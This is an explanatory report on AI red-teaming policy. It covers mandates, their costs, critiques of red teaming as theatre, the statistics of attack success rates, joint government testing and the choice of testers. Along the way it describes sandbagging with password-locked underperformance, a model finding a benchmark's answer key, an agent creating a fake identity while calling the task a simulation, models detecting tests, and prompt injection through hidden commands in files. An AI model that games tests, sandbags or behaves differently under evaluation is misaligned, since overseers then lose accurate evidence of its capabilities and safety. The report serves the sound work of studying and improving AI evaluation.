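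A large developer can easily afford red teaming. According to figures collected by Ofcom, OpenAI had about 50 outside experts test GPT-4 for 10 to 40 hours each, apparently for around $100 an hour, or $50,000 to $200,000 in total. At a company with five employees, red teaming that took 143 working days would occupy the whole staff for nearly six weeks. The full cost of complying with a law is higher. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that compliance with the EU AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add as much as 17% to development costs. Those are upper limits, and they include legal advice and paperwork as well as testing.

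The usual reply is that the duty should scale with the risk. The American state laws reserve their main duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and very few small firms could pay for the computing power that brings a model under Article 55. Ofcom also points out that red teaming is flexible enough for one person checking a handful of harms to be useful. A law could require a small check like this from small companies and a full exercise from large ones.

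But revenue and computing power are rough measures of risk. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) finds that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and that the state may then need more legislation. The thresholds also leave out ordinary harms. A small firm could sell a booking chatbot to 30 airlines and expose millions of passengers to harm, yet have no duty to test or disclose under these laws. A law that protected those passengers would have to set its threshold by what a system can do and how many people it affects. Ofcom similarly advises companies to spend more on testing models with more features and more users.

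### Avoiding the law by redefining the system

Every threshold also gives companies a reason to stay just below it. Yew and colleagues study what they call "avoision", conduct that follows the letter of a law while defeating its purpose, and describe how companies might do this under the EU AI Act. They acknowledge that most of their examples are predictions supported by cases from other fields, because the Act is so new.

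One method is to claim that a system isn't AI in the legal sense. The Act covers machine-based systems with some autonomy, so a company could have an employee click "approve" on each of the system's recommendations and argue that the system only gives advice. If the employee approves 500 vouchers an hour, the approvals do nothing to stop the fraudster. The argument would probably fail for the airline's chatbot, which answers customers directly. It is more plausible for the program that ranks pilots, although a court might well reject it.

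A developer can also keep its model out of the class that has to be tested. It can use a very large model to train a smaller one that is nearly as capable, using fewer than 10²⁵ operations. It can also choose benchmarks on which the model looks unimpressive, or train the model to do badly on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. Yew and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models were trained to score poorly on a test unless the prompt contained a password. They compare this to Volkswagen's "defeat devices", which reduced a car's emissions during official tests.

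Yew and colleagues recommend clearer definitions, technical standards for counting computing operations, and risk assessments by independent third parties. The Act itself provides a partial remedy, because the Commission can place a model in the systemic-risk class even if its training stayed below the threshold. A developer therefore gains less by stopping at 9 × 10²⁴ operations than it would under a fixed limit. The American state laws use a fixed limit of 10²⁶ operations, which is simpler to apply but also easier to avoid.

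Sandbagging is harder to stop because it can fool even an honest regulator. Researchers exposed Volkswagen by measuring its cars' emissions on the road, where the software did not recognise a test. The Commission's evaluators could similarly attack the product that customers use, from ordinary accounts and with prompts the developer has not seen.

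## The case that red teaming is the wrong thing to mandate

Suppose a government makes red teaming compulsory for airline chatbots, and a year later all 30 airlines in the country report having done it. One hired six experienced outsiders for a month. Another asked its marketing staff to type rude questions for an afternoon. The transport minister can truthfully tell parliament that every airline has red-teamed its chatbot, but she still doesn't know whether any chatbot is safe.

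Critics of a mandate expect this to be the usual result. They have three complaints, which people often treat as one: nobody has defined red teaming well enough to require it, companies and officials use it to reassure the public, and even an excellent exercise cannot show that a system is safe. Any of these could be true without the others, and each needs a different remedy.

### One name for many activities

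Much of the evidence that red teaming is vaguely defined comes from a 2024 study by Feffer and colleagues, subtitled "Silver Bullet or Security Theater?" They examined six exercises: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on its Gopher model, two by Anthropic on early versions of Claude, and the public event at DEF CON. They also surveyed 104 research papers on red teaming and jailbreaking. They found that practice differed in almost every respect that a law would need to specify.

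- **Threat model.** One of Anthropic's exercises looked for risks to national security, while most teams had a broader aim, such as finding "harmful" behaviour. Some papers assumed that an attacker can only type prompts, and others that he can corrupt the training data.
- **Object tested.** Some experts received models without safeguards, whereas members of the public had to go through a programming interface.
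- **Setting.** Crowdworkers, whom companies pay by the task, and visitors to live events spent 30 to 50 minutes on each task. Two developers kept testing for six or seven months before release. In other exercises a language model did the attacking.
- **Resulting decisions.** Every exercise exposed problematic behaviour, but none led a company to withhold its model. Companies often described their repairs too vaguely for outsiders to judge whether they had worked.

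Six cases are a small sample, and Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that companies may do more behind closed doors than they publish.

A larger review suggests that practice still varies widely. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) examined the instructions for 38 exercises with human testers and 190 automated methods. The instructions differed along 13 dimensions, including length, time limits and whether they defined harm. Some told testers little more than to make the AI behave badly, while others listed categories of harm with criteria for each. The instructions for two exercises that test the same system for the same kind of harm may have almost nothing in common. The review combines old and new work, so it can't show whether practice is converging, but it includes exercises published in 2026. Red teaming is also increasingly hard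 to separate from auditing and content moderation, according to *Organization Matters* (2025), and automated red teaming is increasingly hard to separate from benchmarks, according to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026).

These differences can change the result. Feffer, Qian and colleagues wrote 45 versions of real instructions, gave them all to the same attacking model and aimed 22,500 attacks at five models, one of which was the attacking model itself. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions contained worked examples and 14.4% of the time when they did not. The examples came from particular templates, so other features of those templates may explain part of the gap. Still, a law that only requires red teaming lets each company write its own instructions and so influence how many faults its testers find. Feffer, Qian and colleagues write that an exercise "cannot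 certify the absence of harms it never prescribed". If the airline never mentions flight numbers to its testers, the fact that they report no leaks is little evidence that there are none.

### Reassurance without much information

Feffer and colleagues argue that offering red teaming as the answer to every worry about AI is security theatre, meaning that it makes people feel safer without making them much safer. They say public definitions of red teaming are too loose to support such a broad claim. A company can then use red teaming as a stamp of approval, announcing that it red-teamed a model without revealing what it found or fixed. They do not call red teaming itself theatre, since in all six of their cases it exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

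Shortly after Biden's 2023 order, Fazelpour, Hadfield-Menell and Belli (2024) similarly warned in *Red Teaming AI* that the practice could become a "rubber stamp". A company that chooses the targets, the testers and the criteria for success controls the evidence others would use to hold it to account. In their example of a healthcare chatbot, a competitor's engineers, an academic laboratory and a group representing neglected patients would all look for different faults, so the choice of team partly determines what the report contains.

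In *Security practices in AI development*, Spelda and Stritecky (2025) explain why companies might want this kind of reassurance. Policy-makers ask for safety guarantees that no available method can provide. Developers respond with visible routines, such as repeated red teaming, and announcements of large research programmes, which calm people's unease about powerful models that private companies build in secret.

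The evidence for misuse is weaker than the evidence for vagueness. None of the six exercises stopped a release, which fits the charge of theatre but would also fit if the companies had fixed the serious faults first. Settling the matter would require evidence that officials or customers became less cautious because they heard the words "red teaming". Who does the work is a more direct reason for concern. Feffer and colleagues point out that employees have a conflict of interest and may never recommend blocking a release, while outsiders may recommend it but usually lack the power to enforce it.

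### Who decides what counts as harm

Under a mandate, somebody would still have to decide which outputs are failures. Gillespie and colleagues, who work at Microsoft's research division but say they used no internal information, compare red teaming to the early days of content moderation on social media. At first, platforms asked their own staff to remove whatever the staff felt was bad. The staff often underestimated harms to women and minorities because few of them had experienced those harms. Red teaming also tends to start in-house, with the developer guessing where the greatest risks are. The airline's engineers will probably think of voucher fraud before they think of curt answers to people with foreign-sounding names.

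Feffer and colleagues distinguish risks that people define differently, such as hate speech, from risks that nobody finds acceptable, such as leaking private information. Of the 104 papers they reviewed, 69 dealt only with disputed risks and 19 only with agreed ones. They think this balance is wrong, partly because attempts to prevent disputed harms have produced models that refuse harmless requests. But disputed harms may need more study because people disagree about them, so the count alone doesn't show that researchers wasted their effort.

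*Red Teaming in the Public Interest* examines how people outside the companies could have a say. It comes from Data & Society, a research institute, and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a non-profit that helped host the DEF CON event and so has a stake in public red teaming. It describes a wide range of participants, from community college students to local groups. In one project, state and local election officials helped judge how five models answered questions about voting. But the public usually gets involved after a company has built the system. A passenger at such an event could report that the chatbot leaks flight numbers, but she would have had no say in whether to give it access to them.

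She also could not make the airline act on her report. The DEF CON organisers published a dataset of the conversations in which models produced harmful content, and a later bug bounty programme used it. The dataset helps researchers but doesn't oblige developers to fix anything. The two organisations therefore want developers to be accountable for how they respond to public findings. They also discuss coordinated disclosure, in which testers tell the developer about a fault before they publish it.

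Disclosure doesn't always bring a quick response. Feffer and colleagues describe researchers who found a way to make ChatGPT reveal its training data. The researchers told OpenAI, then published their paper 90 days later. OpenAI made the attack harder and banned it in its terms of use only after the paper came out. Even that response was unusual, because developers' public responses to most such papers were muted.

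### The people who read the output

To test whether a chatbot will help a stalker, a red teamer has to think like a stalker and then read the chatbot's advice, and more skilled testers see worse material. Gillespie and colleagues note that content moderators with similar exposure have developed post-traumatic stress disorder. Red teamers may also suffer "moral injury", distress at having acted against one's own principles, because they have to invent the abuse as well as read it. There is little research on red teamers themselves, so much of this concern rests on the comparison with moderators.

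Employers can warn testers about the material, let them refuse topics and give them breaks. Volunteers and crowdworkers get only what the organisers provide, and confidentiality agreements can stop testers from complaining in public. When nobody visited the on-call therapists at DEF CON, the organisers took this as a sign that the event was safe, but Gillespie and colleagues reply that people may avoid a therapist even when they need one.

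Automation reduces this exposure but does not end it. In Feffer, Qian and colleagues' experiment, one model wrote the attacks and another graded the replies, but the researchers who checked a selection still had to read stories of murder, abuse and self-harm.

A mandate would create more of this work, and companies that wanted only to comply might buy it from the cheapest supplier. That is a good reason for a mandate to cover working conditions, but a weaker reason to have no mandate, because companies already employ people to do this work without being required to.

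### Why a good exercise still cannot show safety

The third complaint is that testers can't check everything a system might do, and better definitions and better treatment of testers would not change that. Spelda and Stritecky borrow an argument about ordinary software. A program with 30 yes-or-no decisions in a row has more than a billion possible routes through it, so testers can try only a sample. They can infer that the untested routes are sound only by making assumptions about how errors are spread, which they don't know. A chatbot accepts almost any text, so its testers face the same problem on a larger scale.

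The model can also change after the test. Spelda and Stritecky cite an experiment in which further training on fewer than 100 examples undid a model's safety training. Even harmless examples can weaken safety training. If the airline trains its supplier's model on old customer emails, the supplier's red-team report may no longer describe the chatbot that passengers use.

Red teamers also behave differently from customers. In interviews for *Red Teaming in the Public Interest*, one practitioner said that "Nobody knows how to red-team for normal users," and an expert in auditing algorithms wanted a separate study, after launch, of how a system affects its users. Six testers who spend two weeks posing as fraudsters may learn a lot about vouchers, but they cannot say how often an honest customer will be told a false refund rule.

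These objections are a good reason not to treat a completed exercise as proof of safety, but they are a weak argument against requiring one. Crash tests expose dangerous cars even though they cannot prove that a car is safe on every road. Spelda and Stritecky propose better security practices and do not call for an end to testing.

### What a standard could answer

A standard could deal with most of the vagueness. A committee could start with Feffer and colleagues' bank of questions, which a team answers before, during and after an exercise. The table below gives a few of the questions, with answers the airline might write.

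| Stage | Some of the questions | What the airline might answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Which version is the team testing? What is the threat model? How much risk is acceptable? | The finished chatbot; a stalker who knows a passenger's name; no flight number without a code |
| During | Who are the testers? What instructions, access and time do they have? | Six outsiders, with written instructions and a copy of the booking system, for two weeks |
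| After | Who may read the report? Who makes the repairs, and who checks them? | The board and the insurer; the booking team; a director who can delay the launch |

The question about acceptable risk matters most for the minister, because a company that has to answer it in advance cannot easily excuse a bad result later. Feffer and colleagues call the question bank the start of a conversation, and they left later research to test whether it improves red teaming.

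A standard would only partly prevent the misuse of red teaming as reassurance. Fuller reports would show when the testing was just an afternoon with the marketing staff, but companies could also use the standard as a new label. If an airline advertised that it follows an international standard for red teaming, passengers might find that more convincing than the old claim that its chatbot had been red teamed, even if the chatbot was no safer.

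A limited set of attacks cannot prove that a system is safe, whatever standard the testers follow. A standard could at most require them to report what they did not test.

The critics also disagree about standardisation. Feffer and colleagues want public guidelines, but *Red Teaming in the Public Interest*, drawing on the example of military red teams, warns that standardisation would threaten a red team's role of standing outside normal procedure in order to question it. A standard that governed only the red-teaming report would partly satisfy both sides.

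### Define it, or require several methods

Supporters of a mandate reply that the vagueness of red teaming is a reason to define it. Many critics agree. Fazelpour and colleagues want red teaming to be concrete, transparent and independent, with democratic oversight where possible. The study most readily cited against a mandate, by Feffer and colleagues, is mainly an argument against a badly written one. They conclude that because red teaming has so many meanings, it needs more guidance and requirements from above. In the public comments NIST received on the subject, they found that even companies with experience of red teaming wanted concrete guidance.

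Supporters can also point out that a law could require more than one method. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) says that red teaming is not a complete solution and lacks a coherent theory, but still recommends public red teaming by third parties as part of a wider testing programme. The EU AI Act already requires adversarial testing as part of a broader duty to evaluate the most capable models. The airline could combine red teaming with a benchmark on refund rules and a review of complaints after launch, which would catch some of the errors that affect honest customers and that red teamers miss. However, a company with a small budget may do all three badly.

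### What the critics would regulate instead

Feffer and colleagues would treat red teaming as one kind of evaluation alongside audits and impact assessments, which examine whom a system may affect and how. They want regulations or agreed good practice to encourage fuller reports on red-teaming exercises. At a minimum, these should state what resources the exercise used, whether it met the goals the team set beforehand, what repairs followed and what other evaluations the system went through. If a law makes red teaming a condition of release, they also want a procedure for dealing with the faults found. They complain that companies rarely mention the option of not deploying a system. Majumdar and colleagues favour "violet teaming", which brings together the people who attack a system and those who defend it, so that finding a fault leads to work on a solution.

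Other critics look beyond the model. A security specialist told the researchers for *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* that his job as a red teamer had been "to tell you that you needed to have a risk assessment". *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* calls for evaluators to examine how a company builds and runs its systems, and to start from the harm people experience in daily life. Gillespie and colleagues ask mainly for research into how red teams make their judgments and how the work affects them. A legislature could support that research by funding it or by giving researchers access.

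A law along these lines might not mention red teaming. It could require the airline to work out whom its chatbot might hurt, show that strangers cannot get a passenger's flight number from it, publish what was tested and what was not, and withdraw the chatbot if a serious fault cannot be repaired. The airline would almost certainly have to attack its own chatbot to show that flight numbers are protected, but a few hours of attacks would not be enough to meet all four requirements.

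Such a law would be harder to enforce than a red teaming mandate, because officials would have to judge the evidence instead of just checking that an exercise took place. Companies could also comply with it superficially, by having an employee fill in an impact assessment the day before launch, just as they could meet a red teaming mandate by having marketing staff type rude questions.

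## Whether red-team results can be repeated and compared

If officials assess a company's red-team results, rather than only check that it held an exercise, they will often have to interpret the percentage of attacks that succeeded. Suppose one airline reports that 1% of attacks on its chatbot succeeded, and another reports 4%. The second chatbot may be easier to attack, but the second airline may also have hired better testers, tried each attack more times or judged the chatbot's responses more strictly.

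How much this matters depends on what the law requires. If the law sets a limit of 2%, the first airline passes and the second fails, which is fair only if both tests would have given the same figure for the same chatbot. If the law only requires airlines to search for faults, the results don't need to be comparable. A tester who gets a passenger's flight number out of the chatbot even once has found a fault for the airline to repair, whatever another team would have found.

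Two supporters of a legal duty to red-team may therefore disagree about pass marks because one treats the results as measurements and the other treats them as discoveries. Supporters of a common standard need results to be somewhat comparable, since they want buyers to be able to rank suppliers. Under voluntary practice, each company only needs to be able to compare its new results with its old ones.

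### What a success rate means

An attack success rate is the share of test attempts that a person or program judges to have produced the forbidden behaviour.

Suppose the supervisor trick gets a voucher out of the chatbot in 1% of attempts. A tester who tries it once will almost certainly get nothing, but one who makes 100 independent attempts, meaning that no attempt affects the next, has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one voucher. A reported success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

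Two chatbots can also have the same average failure rate but different patterns of failure. Suppose testers try 100 tricks on each chatbot. On the first, every trick works 1% of the time. On the second, one trick always works and the other 99 never do. If the testers try each trick once, they can expect one success on either chatbot. If they try each trick 100 times and count the tricks that worked at least once, they will get about 63 for the first chatbot and one for the second. Yet the second may be more dangerous, because a fraudster who learns the right trick gets a voucher every time.

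Even if 300 independent attempts find nothing, the true success rate may still be about 1%, because a trick with that rate would fail 300 times in a row about 5% of the time. Statisticians call the 1% a 95% upper bound. The bound is roughly three divided by the number of attempts, so the airline would need about 3,000 attempts without a success to bring it down to 0.1%. It covers only attacks like the ones the testers tried, so 300 failed attempts to get a voucher are no evidence about flight numbers.

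Finally, the judge makes mistakes. People would take a long time to read 10,000 replies, so a language model often acts as the judge, as the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) notes. Suppose the true failure rate is 1%, and the judge catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies. Among 10,000 replies, it catches 90 of the 100 real failures and also flags 198 of the 9,900 harmless replies. The airline reports 288 failures, or about 2.9%, and more than two thirds of them are false alarms.

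With a pass mark of 2%, this chatbot would fail although its true rate is half the limit. If the airline's repairs halved the true rate to 0.5%, the reported rate would fall only from 2.9% to 2.4%. Testers who know the judge's error rates can correct for this by subtracting the 2% of false alarms from the reported rate and dividing the result by 0.88, the difference between 90% and 2%. To measure those error rates, people must check a good sample of this particular chatbot's replies.

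### When two rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement*, by Chouldechova and colleagues, all at Microsoft, sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that make sense to compare, and each test must measure the quantity it is supposed to measure. To check this, testers need to state what counts as success, what range of goals the attackers have, and what access and resources they get.

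Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a study that compared two ways of getting a Llama 2 model to answer harmful requests. Its researchers reported that their own method succeeded for 89% of the requests and an established method for 31%. But they generated 392 answers to each request with their own method and used a program to pick the one most likely to count as a success, while they generated one answer with the established method. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one.

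Chouldechova and colleagues also reran part of the study. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% under most of the settings they tried, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 answers rose as the settings made the output more random. In another test, they sent plain harmful requests 50 times each and got at least one success for 83% of them. Earlier researchers had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks. Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge that the figures are not strictly comparable because the two tests used different judges. Still, a vendor that sells a sophisticated attack should show that it works better than repeating the plain request.

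Poorly chosen requests can also make a comparison misleading. The supposedly harmful requests in that test of 17 jailbreaks included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten requests about political activity and judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case. They considered seven borderline and two harmless. The test would therefore have made a model look unsafe for answering harmless requests.

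Irrelevant requests can instead lower the success rate. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, advise testers of a banking chatbot to use prompts about banking. If the airline added questions about chemical weapons to its test, which the underlying model nearly always refuses, its success rate would fall even though vouchers would be just as easy to steal. Srivastava and colleagues also warn that a success rate describes only one session and may not be reproducible, and they suggest running the test several times to get a rough figure.

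Using the same judge for every system does not guarantee a fair comparison. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on two systems succeed half the time, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the replies from each. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, so it reports a success rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other. They also cite a study in which the choice of judge reversed the ranking of two Claude models. A judge that followed fixed rules counted 24% of attacks on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet as successful, while a judge based on ChatGPT counted 64% and 36%.

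This limits what a standard could achieve. Process guidance of the kind ISO is preparing could get two airlines to plan and record their tests the same way, but a judge might still misread one chatbot's replies more often than the other's. Most of the evidence comes from chat models that are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products, but the arithmetic applies to any system whose output varies.

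The criticism by Chouldechova and colleagues applies to rates that people want to compare. A red team that only wants to prove a failure is possible needs just one good example.

### What governments found when they tested together

The international network of government AI institutes has tried testing the same models jointly. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot in 2024, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) called a proof of concept. A second exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). A third tested AI agents, with the aim of improving testing methods rather than ranking models. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail.

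Half of the third exercise was about fraud and leaks of private information. Singapore's institute gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal. In others, an honest user asked the agent to do something harmless, such as reading a file, but the file contained a hidden command to send money or private data to a stranger. Two other models and human annotators judged everything each agent did.

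The agents passed 46% and 23% of the tasks on average. Depending on the language, one judge model disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. The judge models were usually more lenient. For example, when an agent started a criminal task and then stopped to ask a question, people failed it because it had started, while some judge models passed it because it had not finished. Disagreement on this scale could easily change whether a chatbot meets a pass mark. Singapore's institute has since explored the problem in a further exercise with more realistic tasks, *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks*.

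The pass rate was hard to interpret because it measured both safety and usefulness: an agent that refused an honest request failed the task. Canadian testers found that one agent handled private information better in Farsi than in English, by 8 percentage points. They suspect that it was worse at carrying out the hidden commands in Farsi, and expect it to become less safe as its Farsi improves.

The results came from a single run for each combination of model and language. With 156 tasks, a difference of two percentage points is only about three tasks, so Seah and colleagues put more weight on patterns of behaviour than on exact figures.

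The other half of the exercise measured how well two openly available models could solve hacking puzzles. Testers from the UK, the EU and Australia used two sets of puzzles, Cybench and the easier Intercode. They normally gave a model ten attempts at each puzzle, and they changed one setting at a time.

| What differed | Effect on the results |
|---|---|
| Set of puzzles | The largest effect; one model solved about 10% of Cybench and two thirds of Intercode |
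| Number of attempts | Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts, then levelled off |
| Randomness of output ("temperature") | One model did worse at high settings; the other changed little |
| Limit on how much text the model could process | Doubling an already generous limit made almost no difference |
| Model's instructions and tools | No significant effect from the few changes they tried |
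| Faults in the test environment | A keyword search found signs of them in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's |

Several settings had little effect, which is reassuring. The small effect of instructions does not contradict Feffer, Qian and colleagues, who changed the attacker's instructions and not those of the system under attack. But Seah and colleagues name one model as worse at high temperature in their detailed analysis and the other in their summary of key findings, which is a small example of why readers need the underlying data.

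Repeated attempts mattered more. One model solved 39 of the 79 Intercode puzzles in some attempts but not others, and the other model did the same with 45. A test with only one attempt per puzzle would probably have produced a different list of solved puzzles each time testers ran it.

Similar faults in a test environment could also mislead red teams. The instructions for one puzzle referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", and Seah and colleagues blame this mistake for four failures in ten attempts. If the voucher function were broken in the test copy of the airline's booking system, every attempt at voucher fraud would fail during testing, even if the chatbot would give fraudsters vouchers after launch.

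All these tasks existed before the testing began, so the exercise was closer to a benchmark than to open-ended red teaming. Fixed tasks should be easier to repeat, but judges and repeated runs still made this much difference. Figures from a team that invents its attacks as it goes will probably vary more.

### Systems that behave differently under test

The calculations so far assume that a chatbot behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes an incident that Anthropic reported in March 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.6 found the answer key to a web research benchmark, and a score obtained that way doesn't measure research ability.

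A model can behave worse under test than in real use, though people usually worry that it will behave better. In the joint exercise, one agent created a fake identity and used it to apply for a US social security number, while describing the task as a simulation and urging responsible use. The testers noticed at least seven such cases in English. An agent that treats a task as pretend may do things it would otherwise refuse, and its test result will then overstate the danger.

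*The Evaluation Differential* proposes measuring the gap by giving the model the same task twice, once under conditions it recognises as a test and once under conditions that resemble ordinary use. Suppose the airline's chatbot leaks flight numbers in 1% of attempts when passengers have names like "Test Passenger 7", and in 4% when they have realistic names. The airline could then claim the 1% rate only for obvious tests. The paper's audit procedure narrows safety claims in this way instead of producing a score.

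The two conditions must otherwise be identical, which is difficult to arrange. *The Evaluation Differential* also cites work by the UK's AI Security Institute on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. In that work, phrasing a prompt as a question rather than a statement changed the result by 24 percentage points. A gap between two conditions may therefore come from the wording rather than from test awareness.

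*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that test awareness erodes trust in "some assessments". If a red team makes the chatbot reveal a real weakness in the booking system, the weakness exists even if the model recognised the test. Test awareness erodes trust in a clean result much more, because the chatbot may have behaved well only because it recognised the test. It is therefore a bigger problem for a pass mark, which relies on clean results, than for a duty to search for weaknesses.

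A test can also mislead even when the model behaves consistently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as confirming false beliefs, yet their benchmark scores hardly changed. If an airline gave its chatbot a friendlier tone, the chatbot could become more likely to agree with a customer who cites a nonexistent refund rule, and the airline's old tests might not show this.

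Red-team results also go out of date. In the Duke University study, the same prompts succeeded more often in February than in January. Defences that passed fixed tests have failed against attackers who adapted their methods.

### What testers can repeat

A red team can repeat much of its work. Two teams can test the same scope, such as the finished chatbot with a copy of the booking system, with the same budget of hours and attempts. They can apply the same judging rules, for instance that a reply fails if it contains any part of a flight number. With full logs, a third team can replay each attack and check how the others scored it. The airline can also rerun every successful attack as a regression test after each update.

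Nobody can repeat a discovery in the same way. Once a team knows that the chatbot obeys hidden commands in emails, it cannot discover this again. A new team with the same brief may spend its two weeks on something else, which is partly why the airline hired it.

A regulator could set a pass mark for known faults and also require a search for new ones. The pass mark might be no leaked flight number in 3,000 attempts with attacks that have worked before. Testers would have to vary the wording of those attacks to stop suppliers from training for the test. The result would show whether the airline had repaired the faults it knew about, but not how many others remained.

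### What a minimum report should contain

Chouldechova and colleagues ask testers to define what they are measuring, check that their requests are really harmful and publish the judge's error rates for each system. Seah and colleagues want every report to include the number of samples and a confidence interval, the range in which the true rate plausibly lies. A minimum report could combine this advice with the facts buyers need about the team.

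| Item | What the airline might write |
|---|---|
| System | Version, date, hidden instructions, temperature and connected tools |
| Goals | Get a voucher without entitlement; get a flight number from a passenger's name |
| Team | Six outsiders, paid by the airline, with two weeks and a copy of the booking system |
| Attempts | 40 tricks, 100 attempts at each, every attempt in a new conversation |
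| Counting rule | The rate for each trick, and the number of tricks that worked at least once |
| Results | Three tricks produced vouchers; no flight numbers leaked in 300 attempts, so the rate for those attacks may still be 1% |
| Judge | A language model; two people checked 500 replies and found that it caught 90% of failures and wrongly flagged 2% of harmless replies |
| Faulty runs | The team left out 12 runs in which the voucher function was down |
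| Signs of test awareness | The chatbot mentioned a simulation in three conversations |
| Repairs | The airline fixed two voucher tricks and retested them; one still works |
| Not tested | Photographs, voice calls and languages other than English |

The airline should also keep a full record of every attempt, even if it shows outsiders only the summary. Chouldechova and colleagues ran their own experiments because the data others had logged was not detailed enough to answer their questions. If the airline records only that a trick "worked", nobody can later calculate how often it did.

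Such a report would not make any two rates comparable. It would let a reader see when they are not.

### An experiment that could settle the matter

The joint exercises do not show whether separate teams would reach the same verdict on one system. Singapore's institute ran the main tests of fraud and leaks for everyone, and the other institutes mostly judged the results in their own languages.

In a better experiment, eight accredited teams would test the same two chatbots, one of which the organisers had secretly weakened. The teams would have equal time and access, would not contact each other and would not know which chatbot had been weakened. Half would start with the weakened chatbot and half with the other, so that practice did not favour either. A separate panel would judge all the replies without knowing which team had produced them. At Ofcom's estimate of about €71,500 for one exercise,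 the 16 tests would cost a little over €1.1 million.

The organisers would first check whether the teams ranked the chatbots in the same order, and how far their success rates differed. They would then count the faults that both teams found. If, for example, one team finds ten faults and another finds eight, with four on both lists, the second team has found 40% of the first team's faults. If it also found 40% of all the faults, its eight faults imply a total of 20, and six of those are on neither list. The true total is probably higher, since both teams are likely to find the easy faults first.

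If nearly all the teams identified the weaker chatbot and reported similar rates, a pass mark would be realistic, at least for chatbots of that kind. If they disagreed about the ranking, a pass mark would partly reward the airline's choice of testers. If they agreed on the ranking but found mostly different faults, the regulator would have a good reason to require a second team, even for a chatbot that had passed.

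## Who should do the testing, and on what terms

If the regulator requires a second team, the airline could use its own security staff, hire a specialist firm, ask a government institute for help, or invite researchers and passengers to attack the chatbot. The 2023 workshop summarised by Hicks and colleagues concluded that who does the red teaming, and in what context, affects how well it works. The choice also affects what passengers learn afterwards, because some testers can publish their findings and others need permission.

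### Four kinds of tester

The developer's own team usually has the best access. It can read the code, try unreleased versions and ask the engineer who wrote a safeguard how it works. It may also have the most skill. NTIA, which advises the US president on telecommunications and information policy, cites a developer's remark that talent is concentrated inside private AI laboratories. But colleagues tend to share assumptions. If everyone at an airline believes that customers never see internal job titles, its testers may not think to pose as a supervisor. OpenAI similarly cites protection against "self-confirmation" as a reason for using outsiders.

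A hired firm brings techniques that worked on other clients' systems, but it sees only what its contract allows, and the client normally decides who reads the report.

A government institute has no customers to lose, but it may still need a developer's goodwill. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* explains that these agreements were voluntary. The European Commission is in a stronger position because the AI Act lets it evaluate the most capable models without the developer's consent. Neither body is likely to test small commercial matters such as an airline's vouchers.

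Independent researchers and members of the public do not depend on the developer, and they far outnumber its own testers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists weaknesses that outsiders found after release, including jailbreaks in languages with little training text. Outside testers usually see only the finished product. When a chatbot refuses a request, they often cannot tell whether the model or a separate filter blocked it, so they may credit the wrong safeguard.

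| Tester | Access | Skill | Independence | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | Usually the fullest | High, with shared blind spots | Lowest | The employer decides |
| Hired firm | Whatever the contract allows | Varies by firm | Limited, since the client pays and may hire it again | Usually needs the client's consent |
| Government institute | By agreement, or by law in the EU | High for grave dangers | No commercial tie, but may need cooperation | Depends on the agreement and on secrecy rules |
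| Independent researchers and the public | Mostly the finished product | From expert to none | Highest | Free in principle, but terms of service may deter them |

Some testers do not fit neatly into one row. METR is a non-profit that takes no fee, but it works inside AI companies by agreement with them. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models. A rival has the skill to test a model and a motive to find faults, though it might go easy on a company that will test its models in return. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying after the exchange that no single research team can explore every useful test.

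### Payment, secrecy and deadlines

Suppose a firm tests the airline's chatbot four times a year for €30,000 a test. If the firm reports a fault that delays a launch, it risks losing a contract worth €120,000 a year. It can protect that contract without lying, by grading the flight number leak "medium" or by spending its last three days on vouchers because the airline asked about them. Some people who advised NTIA warned that an auditor can satisfy every formal rule on independence and still be "captured" by whoever pays.

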